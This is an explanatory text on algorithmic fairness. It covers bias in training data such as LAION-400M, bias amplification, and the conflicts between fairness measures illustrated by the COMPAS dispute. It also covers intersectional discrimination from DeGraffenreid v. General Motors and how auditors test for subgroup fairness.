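Captions that aren't hateful can still, taken together, create a stereotype. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find about 200 million people in the collection's pictures and guess their sex and race from appearance. The software labeled about 42% as men and 35% as women. It labeled 28% as White, roughly four times the share labeled as Black, the next largest group, and could not assign a race to more than half. Guessing race from a picture is unreliable, but on a sample of 648 images the software's labels matched those of two human annotators almost as well as the annotators' labels matched each other.

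The researchers then selected pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Compared with their shares of the whole collection, Black people's share of these pictures was 51% higher, Middle Eastern people's was about three times as high, and White people's was 22% lower. Captions that a model wrote for the people in the collection rarely used crime words, so using new captions might weaken the link between some groups and crime.

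### How a skew becomes an association and grows

CLIP learns to score each picture higher with its own caption than with other captions. If most pictures captioned "nurse" show women, anything in a picture that suggests a woman becomes useful evidence for "nurse". Similarly, a language model learns to predict the next word. If "she" follows "the nurse said" more often than "he" does, the model makes better predictions by favouring "she".

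Girrbach and colleagues measured how closely models follow such counts. For more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women in pictures with that word in the caption. They then measured how much closer CLIP placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. The counts alone explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% for Stable Diffusion, which generates images. An inspector with access to the training data can therefore predict much of a model's gender bias before training. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the captioned pictures showed people who were not White.

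A model can also exaggerate the skew, which researchers call bias amplification. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a model that names the activity in a picture and who is doing it. They defined the bias of an activity o towards a group g as

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′),

where c(o, g) is the number of pictures showing that group doing the activity, and the sum covers all groups. Amplification is the bias in the model's output minus the bias in the training data. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking but in only 16% of the model's answers for new pictures. Across all activities, the average amplification was 5 percentage points. It was 7 points for activities in which one sex already made up at least 70% of the people.

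A model can exaggerate an imbalance in its data even when it makes the best guess every time. Suppose 200 women and 100 men are cooking in 300 pictures, and the person is clearly visible in half of the pictures of each sex. The model labels those 150 correctly. In the other 150, only the kitchen is clear, so the model labels every cook a woman because two in three cooks are women. In total it labels 250 cooks as women and 50 as men, which reduces men's share from 33% to 17%.

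Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification in this task by 40% with almost no loss of accuracy. Their method adjusts the answers for a whole batch of pictures until the share of men in each activity is close to the share in the training data. In the cooking pictures, men's share rose from 16% to 20%. A perfect correction would have raised it only to 33%, the share in the training data.

### When the data misrepresent the world

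Matching the training data is a poor goal if the data are wrong about the world. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) tested whether online media misrepresent age in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, published in Nature. The US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men, but in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women looked younger than men when shown in occupations and social roles.

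People might perceive women as younger than they are, so the researchers also used photographs of celebrities whose ages were known. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on the film website IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. This rules out misperception for celebrities, although casting decisions may explain much of that gap. The census comparison covers ordinary jobs, but only by industry, because the census figures did not give age and sex together for each occupation. In production and services, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google's images showed the men as older.

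Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, for example, roles more strongly associated with men were more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. They also asked ChatGPT to write résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had almost a year less experience.

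The distortion affects people as well as models. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google for images of occupations, picked one for each, and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. Those who picked an image of a woman gave an estimate 5.5 years lower than those who picked an image of a man for the same occupation.

According to Stanford University (2025), the researchers criticise companies for relying too much on simplistic filtering. Their results illustrate why it fails here. A filter that judges one item at a time would have no reason to remove a harmless photograph of a young woman at work, because the distortion appears only when the images are counted together.

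### What better curation achieved and cost

One alternative to scraping is to ask people for their pictures. Sony AI did this for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025 with a paper in Nature. It contains more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*. The participants gave informed consent and were paid. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, explain that testers can compare results by camera and lighting as well as by demographic group, which can help them tell errors caused by poor lighting from other errors.

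Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) reports that the work on FHIBE took three years. LAION-400M has about 40,000 times as many pictures as FHIBE, so this method can produce a good test but can't yet replace scraped training data.

For text, the best evidence comes from changing the training data and measuring the bias afterwards. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on small language models. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender switched, for example "she is a surgeon" for "he is a surgeon". This made the training data about 59% larger. The model trained on it was slower at first to learn some features of language, but with longer training it performed almost as well as a model trained on the original text. The original model grew steadily more biased, but the new one did not.

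The researchers also trained a model on a collection with the same number of extra sentences, but these were duplicates chosen at random. Its performance fell as much as the balanced model's, but its bias fell only slightly, so most of the reduction in bias came from balancing the sexes. Repeating the main experiment with other random starting points gave similar results. It is not yet known whether the method works as well for large models, or for stereotypes that do not depend on a pair of words like "he" and "she".

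Experiments like this are uncommon. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) points out that most researchers test cleaned-up data by further training an existing model on it. By then, the model may already have much of its bias. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows more than 780 saved versions of language models, including models trained on 25 different mixtures of text. Bias appeared very early in training, and later stages changed it only slightly.

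### Does removing harmful text help?

A model that has never seen abuse may be unable to recognise it, which is a reason not to remove all hateful text before training, even if early training matters so much. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* describes an experiment that supports this. Filtering out toxic text made models write less of it but also made them worse at identifying it.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested the effect of adding increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, to the clean text of C4. Models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxic output, those trained on 4chan text became less toxic than the others. Toxicity was also easier to detect in these models' internal activity, which may have made it easier to suppress.

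Filtering works for some purposes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats kept models from learning about them, even when people later tampered with the models. Filtering has been less successful against toxicity. One hypothesis is that a model can be safer without some specialist knowledge, but needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

These experiments measured toxicity rather than stereotypes, and the benefit of toxic text depended on steering the model after training. Developers have good reason to filter toxic text if they will release a model without steering it, but those who plan to steer it could reasonably keep more of the text, which would also preserve some of the harmless pages that word lists remove.

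## Choosing which measure of fairness to equalise

A developer with sound data still has to decide which measure of fairness to equalise across groups. The lender in the first example treated groups A and B equally by some measures but not by others. When base rates differ, equalising one measure usually leaves another unequal. Some researchers doubt that developers should equalise any of them. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that equalising these measures can harm the groups they are meant to help.

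### Whom each measure protects

Demographic parity protects a group's share of the loans, jobs or places on offer, whatever the reason for any gap. Because it ignores the label, it suits decisions with no trustworthy record of outcomes, as well as those meant to spread opportunity, such as who sees a job advertisement. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions but difficult to justify for predicting crime. A court that used it would have to flag the same share of every group, even if one group reoffended twice as often.

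Equalized odds protects people from a higher risk of error because of their group. When it isn't met, reliable borrowers in one group may be refused loans more often than reliable borrowers in another. It matters most when a mistake punishes someone. Suppose a court jails everyone a model flags for a year and releases everyone else. Chouldechova shows that, among people who would not have reoffended, the gap in average jail time between two groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the sentence. If the false positive rates differ by 20 percentage points, such people in the worse-off group spend an average of about ten more weeks in jail. However, equalized odds requires knowing the true outcomes for everyone, including people the decision-maker refused.

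Calibration ensures that a score means the same thing for every group. In Broward County, Florida, about 55% of women who scored 7 out of 10 on the court risk score COMPAS reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score, according to Corbett-Davies and colleagues. A judge who treated every 7 alike would hold women to a stricter standard than men. Calibration suits scores that a person reads before making a decision.

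Calibration alone, though, protects very little. Suppose 40% of the people in B would repay, and the lender gave everyone in B a score of 40%. The scores would be calibrated, but with a threshold of 50% nobody in B would get a loan. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier version of the same paper, describe a bank that discriminates in much this way by scoring applicants on their zip codes alone. Calibrated scores can also disadvantage a group by accident. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so fewer of their members reach a high cut-off.

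### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from counting. In a group of N applicants with base rate p, pN would repay, and the model approves TPR × pN of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. If the precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV bad loans for every good one. The model therefore approves TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV people who default. Dividing by the (1 − p)N applicants who would default gives the false positive rate:

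FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The lender's precision and true positive rate are both 80% in each group, so the equation gives:

- Group A: 0.6/0.4 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 30%
- Group B: 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 13.3%

Only the base rate differs between the two lines. Chouldechova used this equation to show that if base rates differ, a model with equal precision across groups cannot also have equal true and false positive rates. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as a model that never approves a defaulter, so its false positive rate is zero in every group, or one that approves nobody, so its precision is undefined.

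Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required scores to be calibrated within each group and to have equal averages across groups, both for people who would repay and for people who would default. Calibrated scores average to the group's base rate, p. If the average score is y for people who would repay and x for those who would default, then py + (1 − p)x = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). With y at 80% in both groups, defaulters must average 30% in A and 13.3% in B. Both averages can match across groups only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect, with y = 1 and x = 0. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

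### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of an argument about COMPAS, which courts use to help decide whom to release before trial. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. A false positive is someone who was predicted to reoffend but was not arrested again, and the error harms that person.

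| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: flagged, among those not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: not flagged, among those arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision: arrested again, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that precision was the right test and that its tool passed. The tool could not have passed both tests, because the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If both groups had had the error rates of White defendants, precision would have risen to 70% for Black defendants, compared with 59% for White defendants. Chouldechova also calculated that matching only the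 false positive rates, while keeping precision equal, would have made the tool miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again.

Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among people who were not arrested again, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. They were still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

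*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error in ProPublica's data that had raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not settle the argument.

Philosophers have since taken both sides, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only statistical measure that fairness requires, because without it the same score is stronger evidence for one group than for another. Babic and Johnson King compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, and treat a difference as a sign that the decision-maker does not care about the groups equally. The lender passes their test, with one false positive for every false negative in both groups. COMPAS made about 1.5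 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and about 0.8 among White defendants.

### Choosing by the cost of each error

Another approach is to set one threshold for everyone, based on the loss from each kind of mistake, as in the earlier lending example. Corbett-Davies and colleagues apply this to medicine. If early treatment for diabetes is worth 50 times the cost of a blood test, doctors should test anyone whose risk of diabetes is at least 2%.

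To try this on the lender, suppose its scores are accurate and applicants fall into four bands.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 150 | 100 | Approve |
| 70% | 150 | 100 | Approve |
| 30% | 200 | 50 | Refuse |
| 10% | 0 | 250 | Refuse |

These numbers reproduce the original results exactly, with a threshold of 50% for both groups. If a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, as assumed earlier, the threshold should be 86%, and the lender has been approving 250 people it should refuse. None of the fairness measures would reveal that mistake.

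The bands also show why unequal error rates can mislead. Everyone faced the same threshold, yet A's false positive rate was more than twice B's. Three-quarters of B's defaulters scored 10% and were easy to refuse, while nobody in A scored that low. Evidence of a discriminatory threshold is found among people who score close to it, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people whose cases were never in doubt. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

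A group's error rate can even fall without any decision improving. If another 200 people from A applied, all certain to default, and the lender refused them all, A's false positive rate would fall from 30% to 15%. Making predictions worse can have the same effect. Corbett-Davies and Goel started with a model of violent reoffending that, among Black defendants, ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time. They blurred its scores for this group until the false positive rate matched that of White defendants. The ranking was then right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

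Counting costs still requires moral judgement, because someone has to decide whose costs to include. A bank may ignore what a default does to the borrower. The method also assumes the scores are accurate, so a bank whose model has little information about B could refuse many reliable people there, even while applying the same threshold to everyone.

### When equality leaves both groups worse off

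Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate their objection with diabetes screening, using survey data on about 15,000 US adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans had the disease. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. To test 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for White Americans. Asian Americans with a risk between 1.5% and 2.2% would then miss a useful test, and White Americans with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would have an unnecessary one.

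The same thing can happen with loans. If the lender approved 250 people in each group, it would refuse 50 applicants in A who each had a 70% chance of repaying, and 35 of them would have repaid. It would approve 50 more applicants in B who each had a 30% chance, and 15 would repay while 35 would default. Group B would get more loans, but it would be worse off overall if the harm a default does to a borrower is more than about 43% of the benefit of a repaid loan.

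For bail decisions, Corbett-Davies and Goel assumed that courts should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. To equalise false positive rates, courts would instead have to detain White defendants at a 17% risk and Black defendants at 31%. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two figures, but the surrounding argument makes the direction clear.) If most victims live in the defendant's own community, the higher threshold for Black defendants would lead to more violent crime in Black communities.

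Screening is the easiest case for this objection, because a health service could test everyone and patients don't compete with one another. College places are scarce, and colleges may want a diverse class as well as a well-prepared one. In such cases, Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that a policy satisfying equalized odds is almost always Pareto dominated, meaning that some other feasible policy does better on every goal. By dropping the requirement, an admissions office could admit a class that is better prepared and includes more students from the disadvantaged group.

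That theorem does not extend to demographic parity or to equal false positive rates alone. With two groups, a college sets two thresholds. The number of places fixes one, and demographic parity can fix the other. Equalized odds adds two conditions, one more than the remaining threshold can meet. Therefore, a college or lender that values giving the disadvantaged group a larger share can sometimes choose demographic parity without waste, by taking the highest scorers in each group.

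### Settling for approximate equality

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few users need. According to davidhoze's *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*, Bell and colleagues argued in 2023 that practitioners have much more room to satisfy several fairness measures at once if they tolerate small gaps, of 2% to 10%. Chouldechova similarly found in the COMPAS data that letting precision differ between Black and White defendants by up to five percentage points allowed a wide range of error rates.

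How much this helps depends on how far apart the base rates are. If A's base rate were 42% instead of 60%, the lender's false positive rates would be 14.5% and 13.3%, a gap few people would object to. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, the groups must have nearly equal base rates or the predictions must be nearly perfect.

With the actual base rates, the lender could approve 40 of the 50 people in B who have a 30% chance of repaying. The largest gap would fall from 20 percentage points to 12, and the impact ratio would reach 0.8.

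| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 71.7% | 8.3 points |
| True positive rate | 80% | 86% | 6 points |
| False positive rate | 30% | 22.7% | 7.3 points |
| Selection rate | 60% | 48% | 12 points |

Precision and both error rates now differ between groups by no more than ten points. Of the 40 new borrowers, about 12 would repay, compared with five under the lottery described earlier. But the other 28 or so would default, and the lender would still refuse 200 people in A with the same 30% chance of repaying.

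A tolerance in percentage points can also be too generous. With the stricter threshold of 86%, both groups would have a precision of 90% and a true positive rate of 45%, while the false positive rate would be 7.5% in A and 3.3% in B. The groups would differ by less than five points on all three measures, but defaulters in A would be more than twice as likely as those in B to get a loan. The selection rates, 30% in A and 20% in B, would still fail the four-fifths rule.

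### Base rates from flawed records

All these calculations assume that the recorded base rates are accurate, which they may not be. COMPAS is supposed to predict crime, but ProPublica could only count arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group than from another, comparisons of error rates or precision based on arrests can be wrong.

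A small recording error could overturn the lender's defence. Suppose 20 of the 40 recorded defaults in B were payments a month late, which the lender did not count as defaults in A. The true precision in B would be 90%, against 80% in A. The lender would have been choosing safer borrowers in B than in A, although its records showed equal precision.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, object that parity measures leave out how a gap arose and who is responsible for correcting it. These measures also leave out what people are owed regardless of how others fare. A judge who refuses parole to everyone treats all groups equally but may still violate every prisoner's rights. A lender that refuses everyone likewise satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds.

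This objection is a good reason to investigate a base rate before relying on it, but it does not show which measure to use instead. Demographic parity avoids the flawed label, but it cannot identify which refused applicants would repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination has helped cause differences in reoffending, but they deny that changing accurate scores to meet a parity measure would produce better policy. Their argument is persuasive if the differences are real. The lender should correct its records if they created the difference, but if low wages in B created it, more loans on the same terms could leave people there with debts they cannot repay.

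### Choosing a measure before seeing the results

Anyone who chooses a fairness measure after seeing the results can pick one that supports the lender or one that supports its critic. A short written record of the choice, made before the results are known, prevents this.

1. Describe the decision, say which outcome counts as positive, and list what each kind of error costs the person concerned, the organisation and everyone else. Use these costs to set a threshold. Where people disagree about the costs, ask those whom the decision will affect.
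2. State how far you trust the label in each group. If you do not trust it, repair it before using precision, error rates or calibration as evidence of fairness, and compare selection rates in the meantime.
3. Name the measure you will equalise and the harm it is meant to prevent. Choose selection rates if the main concern is a group's share of an opportunity, error rates if it is mistaken punishment or refusal, and calibration if people will read the scores. If the best policy is one threshold for everyone, write that down and accept that other gaps will remain.
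4. Put the estimated base rates into the equation to see what gaps to expect in the other measures. Set the largest gap you will accept, both in percentage points and as a ratio.
5. List the other measures you will publish whatever they show. For scores, Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend a regression of outcomes on the score and group membership. A coefficient near zero for the group suggests that the score means roughly the same thing in each.
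6. Date the record and name the person responsible. If anyone changes the measure later, add the reason and keep the original entry.

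## Why a model can pass for each group and fail their combinations

A developer who has chosen a fairness measure still has to choose which groups to compare. Developers usually compare women with men and, separately, one race with another. A model can pass both comparisons and still reject every Black woman who applies. American lawyers argued over this problem decades before computer scientists studied it.

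### *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*

Before 1970, General Motors employed one Black woman at its car plant in St. Louis, as a janitor. The company cited state laws that limited women's hours and kept them away from moving machinery, and it allowed women on the assembly line only in areas where it could send them home after nine hours. It employed some women to make seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. Between 1970 and 1973 it hired 154 Black women for production work, 137 of them in 1973. A recession followed, and in January 1974 the company laid off workers it had hired after May 1968, which cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. About a quarter of all workers lost their jobs, including every Black woman except the janitor.

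Five of the women sued, arguing that the "last hired, first fired" policy prolonged the effects of the company's earlier discrimination. They lost in 1976, according to the Eighth Circuit's decision on their appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). The district court held that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", because a combined claim would be a "super-remedy" that the law's drafters had not intended. It rejected the sex claim partly because General Motors had hired women before the law took effect, though only one of them, the janitor, was Black.

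The district court thought the women's race claim was viable but wanted to merge it with another suit against the company, and dismissed it when a second judge refused. The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept the lower court's reasoning and reversed part of its ruling. The usual account, which the Women's History Network repeats, simplifies this to say that the women had no case because the company had not discriminated against White women or Black men.

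The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, criticised the "single-axis framework" behind such rulings. Courts looked at race or at sex, and defined discrimination by the experience of each group's more privileged members, Black men for race and White women for sex. Crenshaw found the same habit in the phrase "Blacks and women". A speaker thinking of Black women would need to say "Blacks and white women" or "Black men and all women". Her term for the way such categories combine, intersectionality, is now common in research on fairness.

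### How the averages hide a subgroup

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues gave the problem its name in machine learning, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, a population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and a model accepts only the Black men and White women.

| Accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
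|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can satisfy demographic parity for sex and for race while never accepting a Black woman or a White man. If the true outcome is a coin toss for everyone, such a model also satisfies equalized odds for both. The selection rate for women is an average of the rates for Black women and White women, so a high rate for one group can offset a low rate for the other.

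The example is extreme, and the people harmed in it include White men. When groups differ in size, almost all of the harm can fall on the smallest group. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a model accepts 400.

| | Applicants | Accepted | Selection rate | Compared with an equal 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 50 | 0 | 0% | 20 fewer |
| Black men | 50 | 40 | 80% | 20 more |
| White women | 450 | 200 | 44.4% | 20 more |
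| White men | 450 | 160 | 35.6% | 20 fewer |

The selection rate is exactly 40% for women, men, Black applicants and White applicants. Each group in the last column gains or loses 20 places because these four totals must stay level. If Black women lose 20 places, Black men must gain 20 to keep the Black total level, and White women must gain 20 to keep the women's total level. White men must then lose 20 to keep the men's and White totals level. Losing 20 places lowers the White men's rate by about 4 percentage points and the Black women's by 40.

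The more attributes there are, the more ways a model can pass for each group and fail their combinations. With d yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^d combinations, each with its own selection rate. Requiring parity on each attribute and fixing the overall rate puts only d + 1 conditions on those rates. With two attributes, three conditions apply to four rates, which leaves one degree of freedom. With ten attributes, 11 conditions apply to 1,024 rates.

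### The definition of subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues respond by requiring a fairness measure to hold approximately for a large family of subgroups. For selection rates, let α(g) be subgroup g's share of the population, and let β(g) be the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate. A model satisfies subgroup fairness if

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ for every subgroup g in the family,

where γ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. In the first example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their selection rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so the product is 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125. For all women it is 1/2 × 0 = 0. An auditor who checks women, men, Black people and White people gets zero four times, while an auditor who checks the four combinations gets 0.125 four times.

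The product is the number of acceptances a subgroup is missing, or has in excess, as a share of the whole population. In the second example, the 50 Black women are missing 20 acceptances among 1,000 applicants, so the product is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02.

The formula for false positive rates is similar, except that α(g) counts only the members of g who truly lack the outcome, and β(g) is the gap in false positive rates. Other researchers independently proposed the equivalent for calibration and named it multicalibration.

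### What the size factor lets an auditor ignore

Kearns and colleagues multiply the gap by the subgroup's share α because nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a handful of people. If a model refuses all three applicants in a subgroup, that may be bad luck. But multiplying by the share also makes the permitted gap γ/α, which grows as the subgroup shrinks. The limits below are for a tolerance γ of 0.01.

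| Subgroup's share of the population | Largest permitted gap in selection rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 percentage points |
| 10% | 10 percentage points |
| 5% | 20 percentage points |
| 2% | 50 percentage points |
| 1% or less | Any gap |

The obvious objection is that the smallest minorities get the least protection, although they often need it most. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the product is 0.02 both for White men, whose acceptance rate is 4 points below the overall rate, and for Black women, whom the model never accepts.

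Black women were about 1.8% of the workforce at the General Motors plant, and their layoff rate was about 74 percentage points above the plant's overall rate. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.013, so an auditor with a tolerance of 0.02 would also have passed the layoffs that led to the lawsuit.

A smaller tolerance catches gaps in small subgroups but can also flag chance differences in large ones. To catch any gap above 10 points in a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population, γ has to be 0.002. A subgroup with half the population could then differ from the overall rate by only 0.4 points, which chance could easily produce in a modest dataset.

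Another option is to drop the size factor. Foulds and colleagues proposed such a measure, differential fairness, in 2020, and Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe it in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It limits the ratio between the selection rates of any two subgroups, however small. The model with 1,000 applicants would fail at any tolerance, because one subgroup's rate is 80% and another's is zero. However, a model that happened to refuse all three people in a tiny subgroup would also fail.

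The right version depends on the purpose. The product measures how many decisions a disparity affects, which suits a broad search. It is a poor measure of an individual Black woman's chances, so auditors who use it should also check the plain selection rates of small subgroups with a history of exclusion.

### Why the family of subgroups has to be limited

No useful model could meet a requirement to be fair to every possible set of people. The lender in the earlier example approved 500 of its 1,000 applicants. The 500 it rejected are also a set of people, with a selection rate of zero, so the product for them is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. That is twice the figure for Black women in the first example, and it would be the same even if the lender had made every decision correctly.

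Error rates have the same problem. The lender approved 100 people who went on to default, and the false positive rate among them is 100%. Anyone who can define the group after seeing the mistakes can accuse an imperfect model of being unfair to the people it misjudged. Kearns and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns noise in its data rather than a real pattern.

Researchers therefore limit the family of subgroups to those that a simple rule can describe using protected attributes alone. One family contains conjunctions, such as "Black and female and over 40". Another uses points. An auditor might give 2 points for being Black, 1 for being a woman and 1 for being over 60, and include everyone with at least 3. That subgroup consists of Black people who are women or over 60. A family's VC dimension measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of people that the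 family's rules can split into two groups in every possible way. If this number is small compared with the dataset, the rules can't simply pick out whomever the model misjudged.

If each person were a subgroup of one, the requirement would come close to a form of individual fairness. Subgroup fairness lies between that and the usual comparison of a few large groups.

An audit can check only groups defined by the attributes chosen for it. Kearns and colleagues cite a 2017 ProPublica investigation of Facebook's hate speech rules, which protected groups defined by any combination of listed characteristics, including race and sex. The rules protected White men but not Black children, because age was not on the list.

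Even simple rules produce many subgroups. The middle column below counts the combinations that specify every attribute. The last column also counts subgroups that leave some attributes open, such as women over 40 of any race.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Every attribute specified (2^d) | Any attribute may be left open (3^d) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 3.5 billion |
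| 30 | About 1.1 billion | About 206 trillion |

The district court in *DeGraffenreid* worried about this kind of growth. In a passage that the Women's History Network quotes, it warned of new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", and of opening Pandora's box. The worry was misplaced for race and sex, since two attributes make only four full combinations. But a computer that checked a million subgroups a second would need about an hour for 20 attributes and more than six years for 30. Points-based rules are harder still to check, because an attribute such as exact age or income allows an unlimited number of them.

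### Finding a violated subgroup by predicting the decisions

An auditor can look for a subgroup that the model treats unfairly without checking subgroups one by one. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding such a subgroup is essentially the same problem as predicting the model's decisions from protected attributes alone.

Suppose the model accepts half of all applicants. The auditor makes a table with each person's protected attributes and the model's decision, and leaves out income, payment history and everything else. Anyone who guesses the decisions blindly will be right half the time. A violated subgroup makes it possible to do better:

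1. Take a subgroup g with share α and a selection rate of 1/2 − β.
2. Predict that the model refuses everyone in g and accepts everyone else.
3. Inside g, this prediction is right for a fraction 1/2 + β of people.
4. The overall rate is one half, so people outside g must receive the acceptances that g is missing. Their selection rate is 1/2 + αβ/(1 − α), and the prediction is right for the same fraction of them.
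5. Weight the two fractions by the size of each part. The total accuracy is α(1/2 + β) + (1 − α)/2 + αβ, which equals 1/2 + 2αβ.

For Black women in the first example, αβ is 0.125, so the accuracy should be 75%. The actual accuracy is also 75%, because the prediction is correct for Black women, Black men and White women, and wrong for White men.

The converse also holds. Suppose a learning program finds a rule that predicts the decisions with an accuracy of 1/2 + ε. Let g be the people for whom the rule predicts refusal. By the same equation, αβ = ε/2. A rule that is right 60% of the time therefore identifies a subgroup for which αβ = 0.05, such as a quarter of the population with a selection rate 20 points below the overall rate. If no rule in the family is right more than half the time, and the family includes the opposite of each rule, then every subgroup in the family has the same selection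 rate as the whole population.

Most models do not accept exactly half of their applicants. If a model accepts 10%, a rule that always predicts refusal is right 90% of the time but reveals no unfairness. The auditor can fix this by changing how the program scores each subgroup. In this example, each refused person in the subgroup adds 0.1 to the score, and each accepted person subtracts 0.9. For a subgroup with too few acceptances, the total divided by the number of people in the population is αβ. To find subgroups with too many acceptances, the auditor reverses the signs. To audit false positive rates, the auditor uses the same method but includes only people who truly lack the outcome.

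This method needs only the model's decisions and the protected attributes, so an outsider who has both can use it on a lender that keeps its formula and other data secret.

### No guarantee, but ordinary software often works

Agnostic learning is the task of finding a good rule in a family, even if no rule fits perfectly. Computer scientists had already shown that this is very hard in the worst case, even for conjunctions and points-based rules. Kearns and colleagues conclude from the equivalence that auditing is just as hard. Under standard assumptions about computation, there are populations in which no method can be sure of finding a violated subgroup in a practical amount of time.

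Worst cases may be rare in practice. Programs such as logistic regression and neural networks regularly find good rules in real data, despite the same hardness results. Because the equivalence applies to each dataset separately, a program that can predict the decisions in a dataset can also audit them.

If this kind of audit finds a subgroup with a large gap, anyone can check the gap by counting. Finding no such subgroup doesn't prove that none exists, because the program may have missed one.

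Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested how much this matters. Their model predicted which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime, and they used ordinary linear regression as the auditor. They trained the model to reduce each gap the auditor found, then checked the result by brute force on 400 subgroups defined only by the percentages of Black and White residents. At the start, 61% of those subgroups had a product above 0.02. After about 1,300 rounds, none had a product above 0.0028, so the regression had not missed anything large. The test covered only two attributes, and brute force would be much slower with the 18 they used elsewhere.

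The original model wrongly predicted high crime more often in communities with many White residents and few Black residents, which many people would not expect. An auditor who looked only for harm to Black communities would have missed this.

### Deliberate and accidental gerrymandering

An employer that wants to avoid hiring Black women, and knows that an inspector will check race and sex separately, can offset each rejection by hiring an extra Black man and an extra White woman. The example with 1,000 applicants shows how such an employer could pass the inspection. The inspector could expose this just by checking the four combinations of race and sex.

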